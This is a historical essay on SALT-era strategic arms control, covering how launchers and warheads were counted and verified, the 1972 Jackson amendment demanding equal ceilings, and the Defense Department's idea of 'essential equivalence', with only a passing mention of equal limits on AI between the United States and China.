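# Parity and essential equivalence: equal limits in Cold War arms control and in proposals to restrain AI

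## What did the United States and the Soviet Union agree to count?

From 1969 to 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union held the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) to try to limit the nuclear weapons that each could deliver onto the other's territory. The talks led to two agreements in 1972, together called SALT I, and to the SALT II treaty in 1979. Between SALT I and SALT II, American negotiators began to insist on the same numerical ceilings for both countries, under pressure from the Senate.

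That demand was hard to meet because the two countries had built different forces, and their negotiators could limit only what each government could check from outside the other's borders. Equal numbers in an agreement therefore did not guarantee equal military strength, and neither guaranteed that the two sides would appear equal. Proposals for equal limits on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States and China face a version of the same problem.

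### Launchers and warheads

In SALT, a "strategic" weapon was one that could reach the other superpower's homeland. Both countries had three kinds. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) were based on land, mostly in underground silos. *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the 1979 text reprinted by the National Academies, set their minimum range at 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the two countries' continental territories. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) sat in tubes in a submarine's hull. Heavy bombers were large aircraft of intercontinental range, such as the American B-52 and the Soviet Tupolev-95. A silo, a submarine tube and a heavy bomber each counted as one launcher, officially a "strategic nuclear delivery vehicle".

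During the 1970s, warheads came to far outnumber the launchers that carried them. The cause was the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), a system that lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at its own target. The American Minuteman III, a land-based missile that entered service in 1970, carried up to three. The Poseidon submarine missile, which followed in 1971, carried up to ten. *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1989*, by Robert Norris and Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, lists the yearly totals. The United States had 1,710 missile launchers at the end of both 1969 and 1975, but the number of separately aimed warheads on them rose from 1,700 to 6,112.

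The number and size of the warheads a missile can carry depend on its throw-weight, which is the weight of everything it delivers towards its targets: the warheads in their re-entry vehicles, the mechanism that releases and aims them, and any devices for getting past defences. What a warhead can destroy depends on its accuracy as well as its explosive power. Accuracy matters more against a silo, which is small and protected by reinforced concrete, than against a city, which is large and fragile. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows only with the cube root of its yield, so halving a missile's average miss distance helps as much against a silo as making its warhead eight times as powerful.

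### Why they counted launchers

President Lyndon Johnson's administration chose to count launchers before the talks began. According to *NSSM-28 Report* (Gerard Smith, 1969), Washington told Moscow in 1967 and 1968 that an agreement would apply to launchers, not missiles, "for purposes of simplifying verification". Smith, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, sent this interagency study to the White House to prepare the American negotiating position.

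Verification had to work without inspectors. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), a conference paper by a RAND Corporation analyst, traces the deadlock to 1946. The United States asked for on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union usually answered that inspection was a pretext for espionage. In 1970 Moscow ruled it out altogether. Perry doubted that the Americans would have accepted it in the end either, since Soviet inspectors could then have gone from silo to silo looking under the nose cones. The two countries relied instead on "national technical means", the diplomats' phrase for satellites and other instruments that each country operated itself. In the agreements, each government promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or deliberately hide things from them.

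Satellites were good at finding launchers. The first American reconnaissance satellites, the CORONA series, could photograph buildings, submarines and aircraft, though the pictures showed few of their technical details, according to The Space Review. Silos took a long time to dig and could not move, but missiles were harder to count. A critic of the talks explained in *The Fateful Illusions of SALT II* that satellites could not see inside factories, and that the Soviets often moved finished missiles out at night and in irregular batches. By October 1972, American intelligence could put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 1,527 and submarine launchers at 516, according to the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*, but it could not make a comparable count of missiles in storage. The distinction still mattered ten years later, when the Reagan administration proposed cutting missiles.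 The Congressional Research Service (1982) warned that unless launchers were cut too, a country could cheat by secretly putting extra missiles into the empty silos and tubes.

Warheads were even harder to count because they were hidden under the nose cone. Smith's interagency study concluded that American intelligence could check the numbers of ICBMs and SLBMs within acceptable limits. It could also expect to detect the development of a land-based MIRV at least a year before it was ready, provided that the Soviets tested it over its full range. Once MIRVs existed, however, it could not detect their deployment. Perry called the ability of satellites to distinguish a MIRVed missile from a similar one with a single warhead "nonexistent". Potter (1977), however, listed the belief that the time for a verifiable ban had passed once the missiles were in their silos among the "persistent myths about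 SALT".

The SALT II negotiators partly solved this problem by counting missiles and launchers by type, based on flight tests, which are visible from outside a country. If a government had ever tested a type of missile with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, whatever it carried, and so did every launcher of a type tested for launching it. The negotiators also included all the ICBM silos in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in the MIRV total. These rules gave both governments a count of MIRVed launchers that they could check, but not a count of warheads.

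Edward Rowny, an American general on the SALT delegation, came to think that launchers were the wrong thing to count. "Launchers don't kill," he told interviewers for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*; warheads do, and the Soviets were adding warheads and making them more accurate while the delegates haggled over silos. Later figures support him on the number of warheads. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), MIRVs let the Soviet Union multiply its ICBM warheads in the 1970s without any constraint from SALT. In Norris and Cochran's tables, 1,587 Soviet ICBM launchers carried 1,587 separately aimed warheads at the end of 1974, and six years later 1,398 launchers carried 5,002.

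The count could also overstate the forces a country could use. In June 1979 the United States declared 573 heavy bombers under the treaty. Norris and Cochran list only 376 American bombers for that year, including some medium bombers that the treaty did not cover. Their figure is lower because it leaves out several hundred B-52s that the Air Force kept in storage in Arizona. Those aircraft could not have flown a mission, but the treaty still counted each one as a launcher.

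### How American superiority ended

At the end of 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had 1,653 strategic launchers and the Soviet Union had about 235. The American advantage in warheads was also roughly seven to one. According to *SALT II*, the U.S. Department of Defense's official history of the period, American superiority had helped force Moscow to back down over Cuba, and Soviet leaders responded with a concerted build-up, above all of ICBMs.

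The Soviet Union had 30 ICBM launchers at the end of 1962, 333 at the end of 1966 and 909 at the end of 1968. The United States stopped adding missile launchers in 1967, with 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs. The Soviet ICBM force stood at 1,053 at the end of 1969 and 1,361 a year later. With submarines and bombers included, the Soviet total passed the American one during 1972. The United States still had three times as many warheads then, because of its MIRVs and bombers, so when it lost its lead depends on what one counts.

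None of these dates was decisive for deterrence. Strategists used "parity" to mean that both countries had enough weapons to absorb a surprise attack and still do unacceptable damage in return, even if their totals didn't match. Smith's study showed that the United States was well past that point. It estimated that the American forces left after a Soviet first strike could kill 43 percent of the Soviet population by blast alone. The ICBMs by themselves could kill 39 percent, the bombers 30 percent and the submarine missiles 29 percent. Killing 30 percent corresponded to destroying the 150 largest Soviet cities. For the forces expected in mid-1970, the study estimated that the United States would suffer 110 million deaths if it struck first and 100 million if it struck second. The Soviet Union would suffer 120 million if it struck first and 100 million if it struck second. Because neither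 country would gain from striking first and each could answer whatever the other built, the study concluded that programmes aimed at a significant advantage "would appear to be futile".

Some officials had serious reasons to disagree. James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense from 1973 to 1975, feared that a couple of hundred large, accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could one day destroy the Minuteman force in its silos. An American president would still have missiles on submarines, but those of that generation were too weak and inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos. The president could therefore attack only cities, and the remaining Soviet missiles would then destroy American cities. Others in the government thought this danger was exaggerated. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that a first strike on Minuteman with the existing Soviet SS-9 would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible",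 and analysts on the National Security Council staff believed that the submarines would keep the balance stable even if Minuteman became vulnerable.

Both camps, however, cared little about the total number of launchers. Those who relied on retaliation thought a few hundred more or fewer silos made no difference. Schlesinger worried about throw-weight and accuracy, so equal launcher totals would not have satisfied him.

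The total mattered more in politics because it was simple and easy to compare. New estimates put the Soviet Union ahead in land-based missiles for the first time, with 1,350 in place or in preparation to the United States' 1,054, and the Defense Department leaked them. According to Time's *Arms Control*, the department wanted to keep the public and the American delegation from underestimating the Soviet challenge.

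### Two forces of different design

By the time of the first agreements, the two countries had roughly the same number of launchers but armed them quite differently. Norris and Cochran's figures for the end of 1972 show where each country kept its weapons. The warhead columns exclude reserve weapons and count a cluster of warheads that falls on a single target as one.

| End of 1972 | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
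|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,054 | 1,644 | 1,547 | 1,547 |
| SLBMs | 656 | 2,384 | 503 | 458 |
| Bombers | 457 | 3,845 | 157 | 568 |
| Total | 2,167 | 7,873 | 2,207 | 2,573 |

Three-fifths of Soviet warheads were on land-based missiles, compared with about a fifth of American warheads. Nearly half of the American warheads were bombs and missiles aboard aircraft. Soviet weapons also had much higher yields. Based on the totals in Smith's study for mid-1969, the average yield of an ICBM warhead was about five megatons for the Soviet Union and about 1.6 for the United States. The whole Soviet force had 1,505 warheads with a combined yield of 7,372 megatons, and the American force had 4,206 warheads with a combined yield of 5,826 megatons.

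The large size of Soviet missiles made up for their poor accuracy. American warheads could land within a quarter of a mile of the target, while the Pentagon believed that Soviet missiles could do no better than half a mile, as Time reported in *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. By the cube-root rule, a warhead that lands twice as far from its target needs eight times the yield to be as effective. If Soviet engineers improved their guidance and fitted MIRVs, they would have both accuracy and throw-weight, which is why the size of the Soviet missiles alarmed Schlesinger more than their number did.

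Even launchers of the same kind were used differently. According to Norris and Cochran, at the end of the 1980s the United States kept 60 percent or more of its missile submarines at sea, while the Soviet Union kept only 15 to 20 percent there. The two countries also differed in where their allies were. The United States had promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia, as the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes, whereas the Soviet Union's allies were its neighbours. American nuclear aircraft and missiles were therefore based within reach of Soviet territory. Moscow wanted to include these "forward-based systems" in the count, but Washington kept them out.

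### From Helsinki to Vienna

The talks should have opened in September 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia intervened. The main dates after that are these:

- 17 November 1969: American and Soviet delegations met in Helsinki. Smith led for the United States and opened, as the Arms Control Association recalls in *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began* (2019), by calling limits a mutual interest of the two countries.
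- 26 May 1972: In Moscow, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty restricting missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The second of these allowed the Soviet Union more launchers. It covered silos and submarine tubes and ignored bombers and warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* sets out.
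- November 1974: President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed on equal ceilings, 2,400 launchers for each country with heavy bombers now included. Of these, 1,320 could be launchers of MIRVed missiles.
- 18 June 1979: President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna. Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, and the United States never ratified the treaty, though both governments said that they would keep to its terms, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

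## Why did the Senate ask for equal numbers in 1972?

The Interim Agreement of May 1972 let the Soviet Union keep about 650 more missile launchers than the United States. President Nixon's officials thought American advantages elsewhere made up for the difference. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, doubted those advantages would last, and in September he persuaded Congress to ask for equal limits in the next treaty.

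### What the freeze allowed

The agreement was a freeze on land-based missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (Federation of American Scientists, 1972) barred both governments from starting to build fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, but let them finish those already under construction. It also barred them from converting launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones such as the Soviet SS-9. The text contains no ICBM total for either country. The Department of State (1972), submitting the agreement to Nixon, put the numbers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet figure was an American estimate, because Moscow would not say how many it had.

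A protocol set explicit submarine ceilings of 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines for the United States and 950 on 62 for the Soviet Union. Once the United States had 656 submarine launchers, or the Soviet Union 740, each additional one had to replace either an ICBM launcher of a type deployed before 1964 or a launcher on an older submarine. Adding the submarine ceilings to the ICBM figures therefore gives totals that are too high. The table shows each country before any replacement and after scrapping enough old ICBM launchers to reach its submarine ceiling.

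| Launchers allowed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs, before replacement | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missiles, before replacement | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| ICBMs, after full replacement | 1,000 | 1,408 |
| Submarine missiles, at the ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Either way, the Soviet Union could have 648 more missile launchers, or 38 percent more.

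Some sources give different figures. A Baltimore Sun editorial, which Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield placed in the Congressional Record (1972) for 11 August, gave totals of 2,130 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States. The American total is right, but the Soviet one is 228 lower than the official numbers imply. The Pentagon's official history gives the United States 744 submarine missiles, but the protocol has 710.

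### Why the administration accepted fewer launchers

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, defended the agreement at the White House on 15 June, and Senator John Sherman Cooper quoted him in the debate of 14 September (Congressional Record, 1972). The United States had no ICBM launchers under construction, while the Soviet Union was adding both silos and submarines. Kissinger said the relevant question was "where would we be by 1977 without a freeze?" On this view, the United States conceded nothing, because the Soviet lead already existed and would have grown without the agreement.

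The administration's claim that the agreement would slow Soviet momentum depended on a forecast of what Moscow would have built without it. According to an analysis in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), the administration also deliberately avoided comparing the forces that existed when the talks began. That comparison was awkward because the two countries had almost exactly the same number of ICBM launchers at the end of 1969. Supporters of SALT II still made the same claim about Soviet momentum in 1979, according to *SALT I Revisited*, a critique from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

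Kissinger also pointed to American advantages that the freeze left out: a larger and better bomber force, bases close to the Soviet Union, more accurate missiles and twice as many warheads. The warhead ratio matches Norris and Cochran's count for the end of 1972 if one excludes the bombers' weapons. Kissinger added that the two countries had roughly the same number of launchers once bombers were included. That was true of the forces in service, but less true of the forces the agreement allowed, because the Soviet Union could still finish launchers under construction. With the same bombers added, the allowed totals come to 2,167 for the United States and 2,515 for the Soviet Union.

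Geography helped the United States too. Soviet submarines had farther to travel, and Kissinger said Moscow needed three for every two American ones to keep an equal number on station. By that ratio, the 62 submarines allowed to the Soviet Union were equivalent to about 41 American ones, slightly fewer than the 44 allowed to the United States.

The Soviet delegation also saw the unequal submarine numbers as compensation, but thought they didn't go far enough. On 17 May its leader, Vladimir Semenov, stated that the agreement "only partially compensates" for the imbalance in how the two countries could deploy their submarines. He wanted the later talks to deal with American submarine bases abroad, and he claimed a right to more Soviet submarines if America's NATO allies built more of their own. Gerard Smith rejected the statement a week later. Both men repeated their positions on the day of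 the signing, so the two governments agreed to unequal numbers while still disagreeing about what the inequality was for.

### The equal terms of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Jackson had a precedent for equal numbers in the other agreement signed that day. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited interceptors, missiles that shoot down incoming missiles. Each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 interceptors and 100 launchers in each. The treaty had no end date. Jackson told the Senate that the Soviets had demanded the equal terms.

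The equal terms covered different programmes. The Soviet Union had a defence around Moscow but had not started one at a silo field. The United States was building defences at two silo fields, in North Dakota and Montana, but had not started one around Washington. It had to give up the Montana site in return for the right to defend its capital, a right Jackson noted it was not using. Some of the common limits were also based on one country's equipment. The treaty allowed each side two large radars at its silo field, comparable to those already under construction at such a site, and the only two then under construction at one were in North Dakota.

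Equality was fairly easy to accept here because neither country had built much. It was harder to apply to offensive missiles because each country had well over a thousand launchers and had arranged its forces around them.

### Jackson's argument

The Baltimore Sun quoted Jackson as saying, "You cannot freeze technology." A permanent treaty therefore could not count on better American technology to make up for fewer launchers. The American lead in warheads came from MIRVs, and the Interim Agreement left the Soviet Union free to fit its own. Jackson said that the Soviets had always been able to match American technology when they chose to. The treaty would fix the ceilings on launchers, so the United States would lose the technological lead that compensated for its smaller numbers, while the Soviet Union kept its larger ones.

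Kissinger expected the United States to keep its two-to-one lead in warheads for the five years of the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri, a former Secretary of the Air Force, cited an administration projection that the United States would have 10,000 warheads in 1977 and the Soviets 4,000. These forecasts were an adequate defense of the Interim Agreement, but Jackson was worried about a treaty that would outlast it. The growth in Soviet ICBM warheads after 1974 supported his concern.

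The growth in Soviet warheads also counts against Jackson's remedy, because an equal ceiling on launchers would not have prevented it. The number of Soviet ICBM launchers fell while the warheads multiplied. Jackson recognized part of this problem when he told the Senate that equality should take account of throw-weight, but his amendment did not mention throw-weight.

If technology mattered so much, the negotiators could have tried to limit it. Kissinger said they would do so in the next round, and Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine did not want to rule out limits that better verification might make possible. Jackson replied that the United States could not know how many warheads a Soviet missile carried, or how accurate or reliable it was. He was right about warheads in 1972, before the SALT II negotiators devised a rule for counting missiles by type.

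Jackson also worried that a temporary inequality would become permanent. The numbers might be tolerable for five years, he argued, but they would be "intolerable as the basis for a treaty". The agreement offered some protection against this. Under Article VII, its terms would not prejudice those of the next agreement, and it was due to expire after five years. Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, pointed out that Congress would also vote on whatever came next.

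Those safeguards meant the United States was not legally committed to the gap, but the Soviet Union would still have the extra launchers when the talks resumed. Semenov's statement suggested that the Soviets would ask for further compensation rather than offer to give up what they had. To reach equal numbers, either the Soviet Union had to dismantle launchers or the United States had to build them. Jackson hoped the Soviets would make the reductions. He said they could stop building submarines before they reached 62 and dismantle some ICBMs, many of which were obsolete. Muskie feared that the United States would build more launchers instead, and called Jackson's formula "a prescription for an accelerated arms race".

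The argument about political costs was the least developed in that day's debate. Senator James Allen of Alabama, a co-sponsor of Jackson's amendment, said the agreement froze the United States into "nuclear inferiority". Senator Alan Cranston of California said Jackson had recently warned that a confident and secure Soviet Union would be dangerous. Jackson's opponents responded by pointing to the weapons' destructive power. Senator Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota said two American missile submarines could destroy more than 100 of the largest Soviet cities, and Senator Frank Church of Idaho called the benefit of surplus warheads an illusion.

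Humphrey and Church had a good case about deterrence, but it did not settle whether other governments would treat the country with fewer launchers as weaker. Cranston, who opposed Jackson, had visited Moscow the week before and reported that the Soviets were proud that the agreements recognised their equal status, which was some evidence that appearances mattered. Later research would have to determine whether unequal totals changed how foreigners saw the two countries.

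### Fulbright's alternative

J. William Fulbright, an Arkansas Democrat, offered a substitute for Jackson's text. It called for further limits "on the basis of overall equality, parity, and sufficiency", taking into account all relevant factors of quality and quantity. "Sufficiency" was the Nixon administration's standard, meaning enough force to deter an attack and to keep the United States and its allies from being coerced, regardless of the other side's total.

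Fulbright thought the United States already had overall equality. The Soviet Union had more ICBMs, but the United States had more strategic weapons in all. He objected that Jackson's version would commit the country to catching up wherever its numbers were lower, and would make Moscow doubt that Washington wanted an agreement. Church compared the choice to weighing gold. He said a fair scale would hold every nuclear weapon that each country could use to strike the other, whereas Jackson wanted to leave some American weapons off it.

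Senator Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, worried instead about promising to seek parity in one class of weapon for the next five years, because he might decide that the United States needed superiority, or parity in something else. He said he knew from playing tennis that it was dangerous to play the other man's game.

Jackson replied that equality, parity and sufficiency were three different standards, and that Fulbright had defined them to allow large Soviet advantages. It is hard to think of a plausible agreement that Fulbright's wording would clearly have excluded. To apply it, a senator would have had to decide how many warheads or bombers made up for a silo, which experts disagreed about. Anyone could check whether an agreement met Jackson's standard by comparing two numbers, but those numbers left out most of what Muskie thought relevant, including accuracy, the number of warheads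 and the ability to survive an attack.

The Senate rejected Fulbright's substitute by 48 votes to 38.

### The dispute over "intercontinental"

Even Jackson's simpler standard depended on which weapons were counted. His amendment referred to "intercontinental strategic forces", by which he meant ICBMs, submarine missiles and long-range bombers, but not aircraft on carriers or in Europe. He argued that those aircraft defended America's allies, and that a US-Soviet treaty negotiated without the allies should not limit them. He also thought the aircraft were vulnerable to Soviet medium-range missiles.

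Symington proposed to delete "intercontinental". He said American fighters could reach Moscow with a single refuelling and carry bombs many times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and he asked why Moscow would sign a treaty that ignored these aircraft. In response to the point about vulnerability, he said that Minuteman missiles were vulnerable to the SS-9, yet nobody proposed to leave them out.

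Both arguments had merit. The allies had an interest in the weapons that defended them, but those weapons could still harm the Soviet Union. Whether the limits looked equal would depend largely on which of these considerations determined what was counted.

Jackson's supporters did not agree on what should be equal either. The White House had endorsed his amendment, but on 9 August its press secretary, Ronald Ziegler, declined to endorse Jackson's exclusion of nuclear forces in Europe and said that the negotiators should settle the matter. Senator John Stennis of Mississippi, a co-sponsor, thought that a treaty should balance warheads and destructive power as well as launchers. The amendment became law with the word "intercontinental" still in it but undefined.

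### What Congress enacted

The amendment was part of Public Law 92-448, the joint resolution that authorised Nixon to approve the Interim Agreement. In its central passage, Congress recognised the principle of equality "reflected in the antiballistic missile treaty" and urged and requested the President "to seek a future treaty" that, among other things, "would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces" below those allowed to the Soviet Union.

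This passage set a minimum for the United States but no maximum. A treaty that gave the United States higher limits than the Soviet Union would have satisfied the request, though hardly the principle of equality stated before it. Church complained that the amendment "strives for inequality in the name of equality", but he was objecting to its omission of carriers and forward bases. The law's opening section also endorsed a declaration in which Nixon and Brezhnev had renounced efforts to gain a unilateral advantage (U.S. Congress, 1972).

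The votes, most of them recorded by Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls, show much wider support for the agreement than for Jackson's request:

- 18 August: the House passed its own version of the resolution by 330 to 7.
- 14 September: the Senate rejected Fulbright's substitute by 48 to 38, adopted Jackson's amendment, after some changes, by 56 to 35, and passed the resolution by 88 to 2.
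- 25 September: the House accepted the Senate's version by 308 to 4.

Nixon signed the resolution on 30 September and called the agreement "the beginning of a process". It took effect three days later.

The White House supported the amendment even though it criticised the administration's own agreement. The Baltimore Sun explained this as an attempt to placate hardline critics. Jackson had by then dropped a harsher proposal, which threatened to end the agreement if the Soviet Union pursued a huge build-up. The remaining text was easier to accept because it changed none of the terms agreed in Moscow, and part of it repeated a warning that Smith had already given the Soviet delegation that failure to agree on fuller limits within five years could endanger America's "supreme interests". The administration also continued to seek an advantage in technology. In the same week, a Pentagon spokesman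 said that the department was recommending "technological superiority", since the agreements ruled out superiority in numbers.

The amendment was legally only a request. It attached no condition to the Interim Agreement and did not forbid a president to negotiate or sign unequal limits. It mattered in practice because treaties need the Senate's approval. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block a treaty, and Jackson's amendment had 44 sponsors. They might not all have voted against an unequal treaty, but a president who negotiated one would have risked defeat. By 1974, when the administration was choosing its terms for the next agreement, officials who wanted equal ceilings could cite the amendment against those who preferred to trade advantages.

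## What did "essential equivalence" mean, and how could it be measured?

Jackson's amendment gave the Senate a test for treaties that anyone could apply by comparing two numbers. The Defense Department wanted a standard for the forces themselves, which by 1974 it called "essential equivalence". The term meant that American and Soviet strategic forces should be equal overall, in fact and in appearance, though different in their parts. The definitions contained no formula, and officials disagreed about which measure mattered most.

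### The official definitions

In *Annual Defense Department Report FY 1975*, Schlesinger (1974) told Congress that there must be essential equivalence between U.S. and Soviet forces, and that the Soviet Union and "third audiences" must perceive it too. The United States would tolerate differences between the forces as long as they did "not all favor one party". He described a fair arrangement as one in which both countries kept forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, each could threaten the other to the same degree, and people saw their offensive forces as equal.

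The first two conditions concern what the weapons could do, and the third concerns what people thought of them. Paul Nitze, a former member of the American SALT delegation, made the same division in *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*, where he wrote that the delegation wanted "both the reality and appearance of equality".

Schlesinger cared about appearances because he thought a mistaken belief could start a crisis. He was unsure whether Soviet leaders saw any usable advantage in their growing numbers, but they had been telling various audiences about their lead in ICBMs. A future Soviet leadership might overrate that lead, try to pressure the United States, and discover its error only after the crisis had begun.

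Schlesinger's next report, in February 1975, was more demanding. The Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied for arms control, quoted it at length to attack it in the FAS Public Interest Report's *Inessential Equivalence, Rigid Response, Firing on Warning, and Waste* (1975). Schlesinger now wrote that the United States could not allow major asymmetries in throw-weight, accuracy, reliability or yield-to-weight ratio (a warhead's explosive power relative to its weight). In 1974 a lead in one of these could have made up for a lag in another, but the new wording, read literally, ruled out a large lag in any of them. He also said that the Jackson amendment required equality, although Congress had only requested it.

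Harold Brown, Secretary of Defense from 1977 to 1981, returned to the idea of an overall balance. In the Department of Defense's annual report of January 1980, he wrote that American forces had to be "at least on a par" with Soviet ones, and that others had to recognise them as equivalent. American leads in some areas should offset Soviet leads in others, he wrote, and the Soviet Union should not have a monopoly of any major military capability. Like Jackson's amendment, this standard set a minimum for the United States but no maximum.

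Brown did not think that the end of American superiority had done much harm. He called it "simply a myth" that responsible policymakers had suffered a major loss of leverage. But he thought some Soviet leaders might disagree, and that other governments would act on their own judgement of the balance. He therefore wanted the forces to look equal, partly because others might reach conclusions he considered wrong.

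### How it differed from parity, sufficiency and equal aggregates

The United States already had parity with the Soviet Union, in the sense that neither could escape devastating retaliation. Schlesinger said that even after a worse attack than he believed the Soviets could carry out, American forces could still kill over 30 percent of the Soviet Union's people and wreck more than three-quarters of its industry, while holding a major force in reserve against China. He still wanted essential equivalence, because a country with ample means of retaliation can be behind on every measure that its allies and opponents notice. Officials did not always distinguish the two terms. In his 1975 report, Schlesinger himself used "parity" for equality "as perceived by friend and foe alike".

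Sufficiency depended on what American forces could do, regardless of how many weapons the Soviet Union had. *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*, a passage from one of Nixon's reports on foreign policy, describes the forces' ability to survive an attack, their flexibility and their mix as central to it. If Moscow added 200 missiles and American retaliation remained just as certain, the United States could still have enough, though under essential equivalence it might have to respond. Schlesinger told Congress that the United States was ready to reduce, maintain or increase its forces, depending on what the Soviet Union did.

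Equal aggregates meant that a treaty set the same ceiling on launchers for both countries. Two countries could meet that ceiling exactly and still have very different numbers of warheads. They could also have equivalent forces under unequal ceilings. Schlesinger said that essential equivalence had been the "essence" of the 1972 agreements, although they allowed the Soviet Union 648 more missile launchers than the United States.

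### The Soviet formula

Soviet negotiators spoke of "equality and equal security", a phrase that appears in the preamble to SALT II. They took it to mean that a fair agreement had to take account of every nuclear threat a country faced. For the Soviet Union, these included American forward-based systems, the British and French nuclear forces, and China.

The Soviet Union faced real threats from several nuclear powers. According to Schlesinger, Chinese missiles and bombers could already reach important targets in the eastern Soviet Union, and an ICBM that China was developing would be able to reach the rest. He also expected the Soviet Union and four of its possible opponents to have missile submarines before long. If the Soviet Union had to deter four nuclear powers while the United States had to deter two, equal numbers of weapons would not give them equal security.

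A treaty based on this principle would have been hard to write, because the United States could make claims of its own. It had promised to defend allies within range of Soviet medium-range missiles, which SALT did not count and which the FAS Public Interest Report put at 800. It too was keeping weapons in reserve for China. If each country were allowed extra weapons for each third party it feared, both totals would rise, and both countries could cite China as a reason. Essential equivalence avoided this by comparing only the forces that the two countries could use against each other's homeland, which was also why Moscow could regard it as biased.

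Nitze reported a still broader Soviet idea, the "correlation of forces", which included economic, political and psychological strength as well as weapons. He believed Soviet officials thought this correlation was moving in their favour and therefore expected the United States eventually to accept terms it considered one-sided at the time. This was his interpretation of Soviet conduct, and he was among the sceptics in the delegation.

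### Comparing the forces in 1974

In March 1974, which side was ahead depended on the measure. Schlesinger reported that the Soviet Union had "better than numerical parity" in launchers, even with bombers included. American numerical superiority had disappeared, he said, "in almost every category except that of warheads". The table gives launcher and warhead counts from around that time, taken from Norris and Cochran, and older figures for explosive yield, taken from Smith's interagency study.

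| Measure | Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | End of 1972 | 2,167 | 2,207 |
| Warheads | End of 1972 | 7,873 | 2,573 |
| ICBM throw-weight (million pounds) | Early 1974 | About 2 | 6 to 7 |
| Total yield (megatons) | Mid-1969 | 5,826 | 7,372 |
| Equivalent megatonnage | Mid-1969 | About 5,200 | About 4,300 |

Schlesinger expected Soviet ICBM throw-weight to reach 10 to 12 million pounds if Moscow deployed its three heavier new missiles. A year later, the Defense Department warned that the Soviet total might become six times the American one. The American figure of about two million pounds is an inference from these forecasts, assuming both were for the same Soviet force.

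That comparison leaves out submarines and bombers, where the United States was stronger. The FAS Public Interest Report listed the American leads that the Defense Department seldom mentioned: the payload of submarine missiles, the number of bombers, the accuracy of missiles and the number of MIRVs in service. Bombers carried many of the American warheads but have no throw-weight in the sense used for missiles. Someone could show that the United States was behind by choosing ICBM throw-weight as the measure, or ahead by choosing warheads.

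The leads also changed at different speeds. According to figures the Department of Defense published in 1980, the United States had 9,200 warheads in both January 1979 and January 1980, while the Soviet total rose from 5,000 to 6,000. The American lead in warheads therefore shrank by almost a quarter in a single year. A count of launchers would not have shown this, because the number of Soviet ICBM launchers did not change.

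### Equivalent megatonnage

Adding up megatons exaggerates the effect of large warheads, because much of their energy goes into destroying the area near the explosion more thoroughly than necessary. By the cube-root rule for blast distance, the area that an explosion devastates grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds, because area grows with the square of distance. Analysts therefore calculated the equivalent megatonnage of N warheads, each with a yield of Y megatons, as:

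N × Y^(2/3)

Suppose a country has eight megatons to divide among its warheads. A single eight-megaton warhead scores 4, because the cube root of 8 is 2, and 2 squared is 4. Eight one-megaton warheads score 8 in total. Sixty-four warheads of an eighth of a megaton score 16, because each one scores a quarter. If the areas they devastate do not overlap, the 64 small warheads can devastate four times as much ground as the single large one.

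Measured in equivalent megatons, the United States led in 1969, even though the Soviet force had about a quarter more total yield, because the Soviet yield was concentrated in far fewer warheads. If every warhead had had the average yield for its side, the United States would have had about 5,200 equivalent megatons and the Soviet Union about 4,300. Both figures are somewhat too high, since a mixture of large and small warheads scores less than the same number of average ones, so the American lead is only approximate. The lead did not last. Schlesinger listed equivalent megatonnage among the measures on which the United States had been far ahead until the late 1960s, and by 1974 he claimed a lead only in warheads.

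He was more worried about the future. He calculated that the new Soviet missiles could carry about 7,000 warheads of one to two megatons each. Those ICBMs alone would have between 7,000 and 11,000 equivalent megatons, at least one and a half times the score of the whole Soviet force in 1969.

Equivalent megatonnage is a reasonable guide to the damage a force could do to cities but a poor one for missile silos, because it ignores accuracy. A warhead of an eighth of a megaton must land four times as close to a silo as an eight-megaton warhead to have the same effect. For silos, analysts used a measure of lethality, which divides a warhead's equivalent megatonnage by the square of its typical miss distance.

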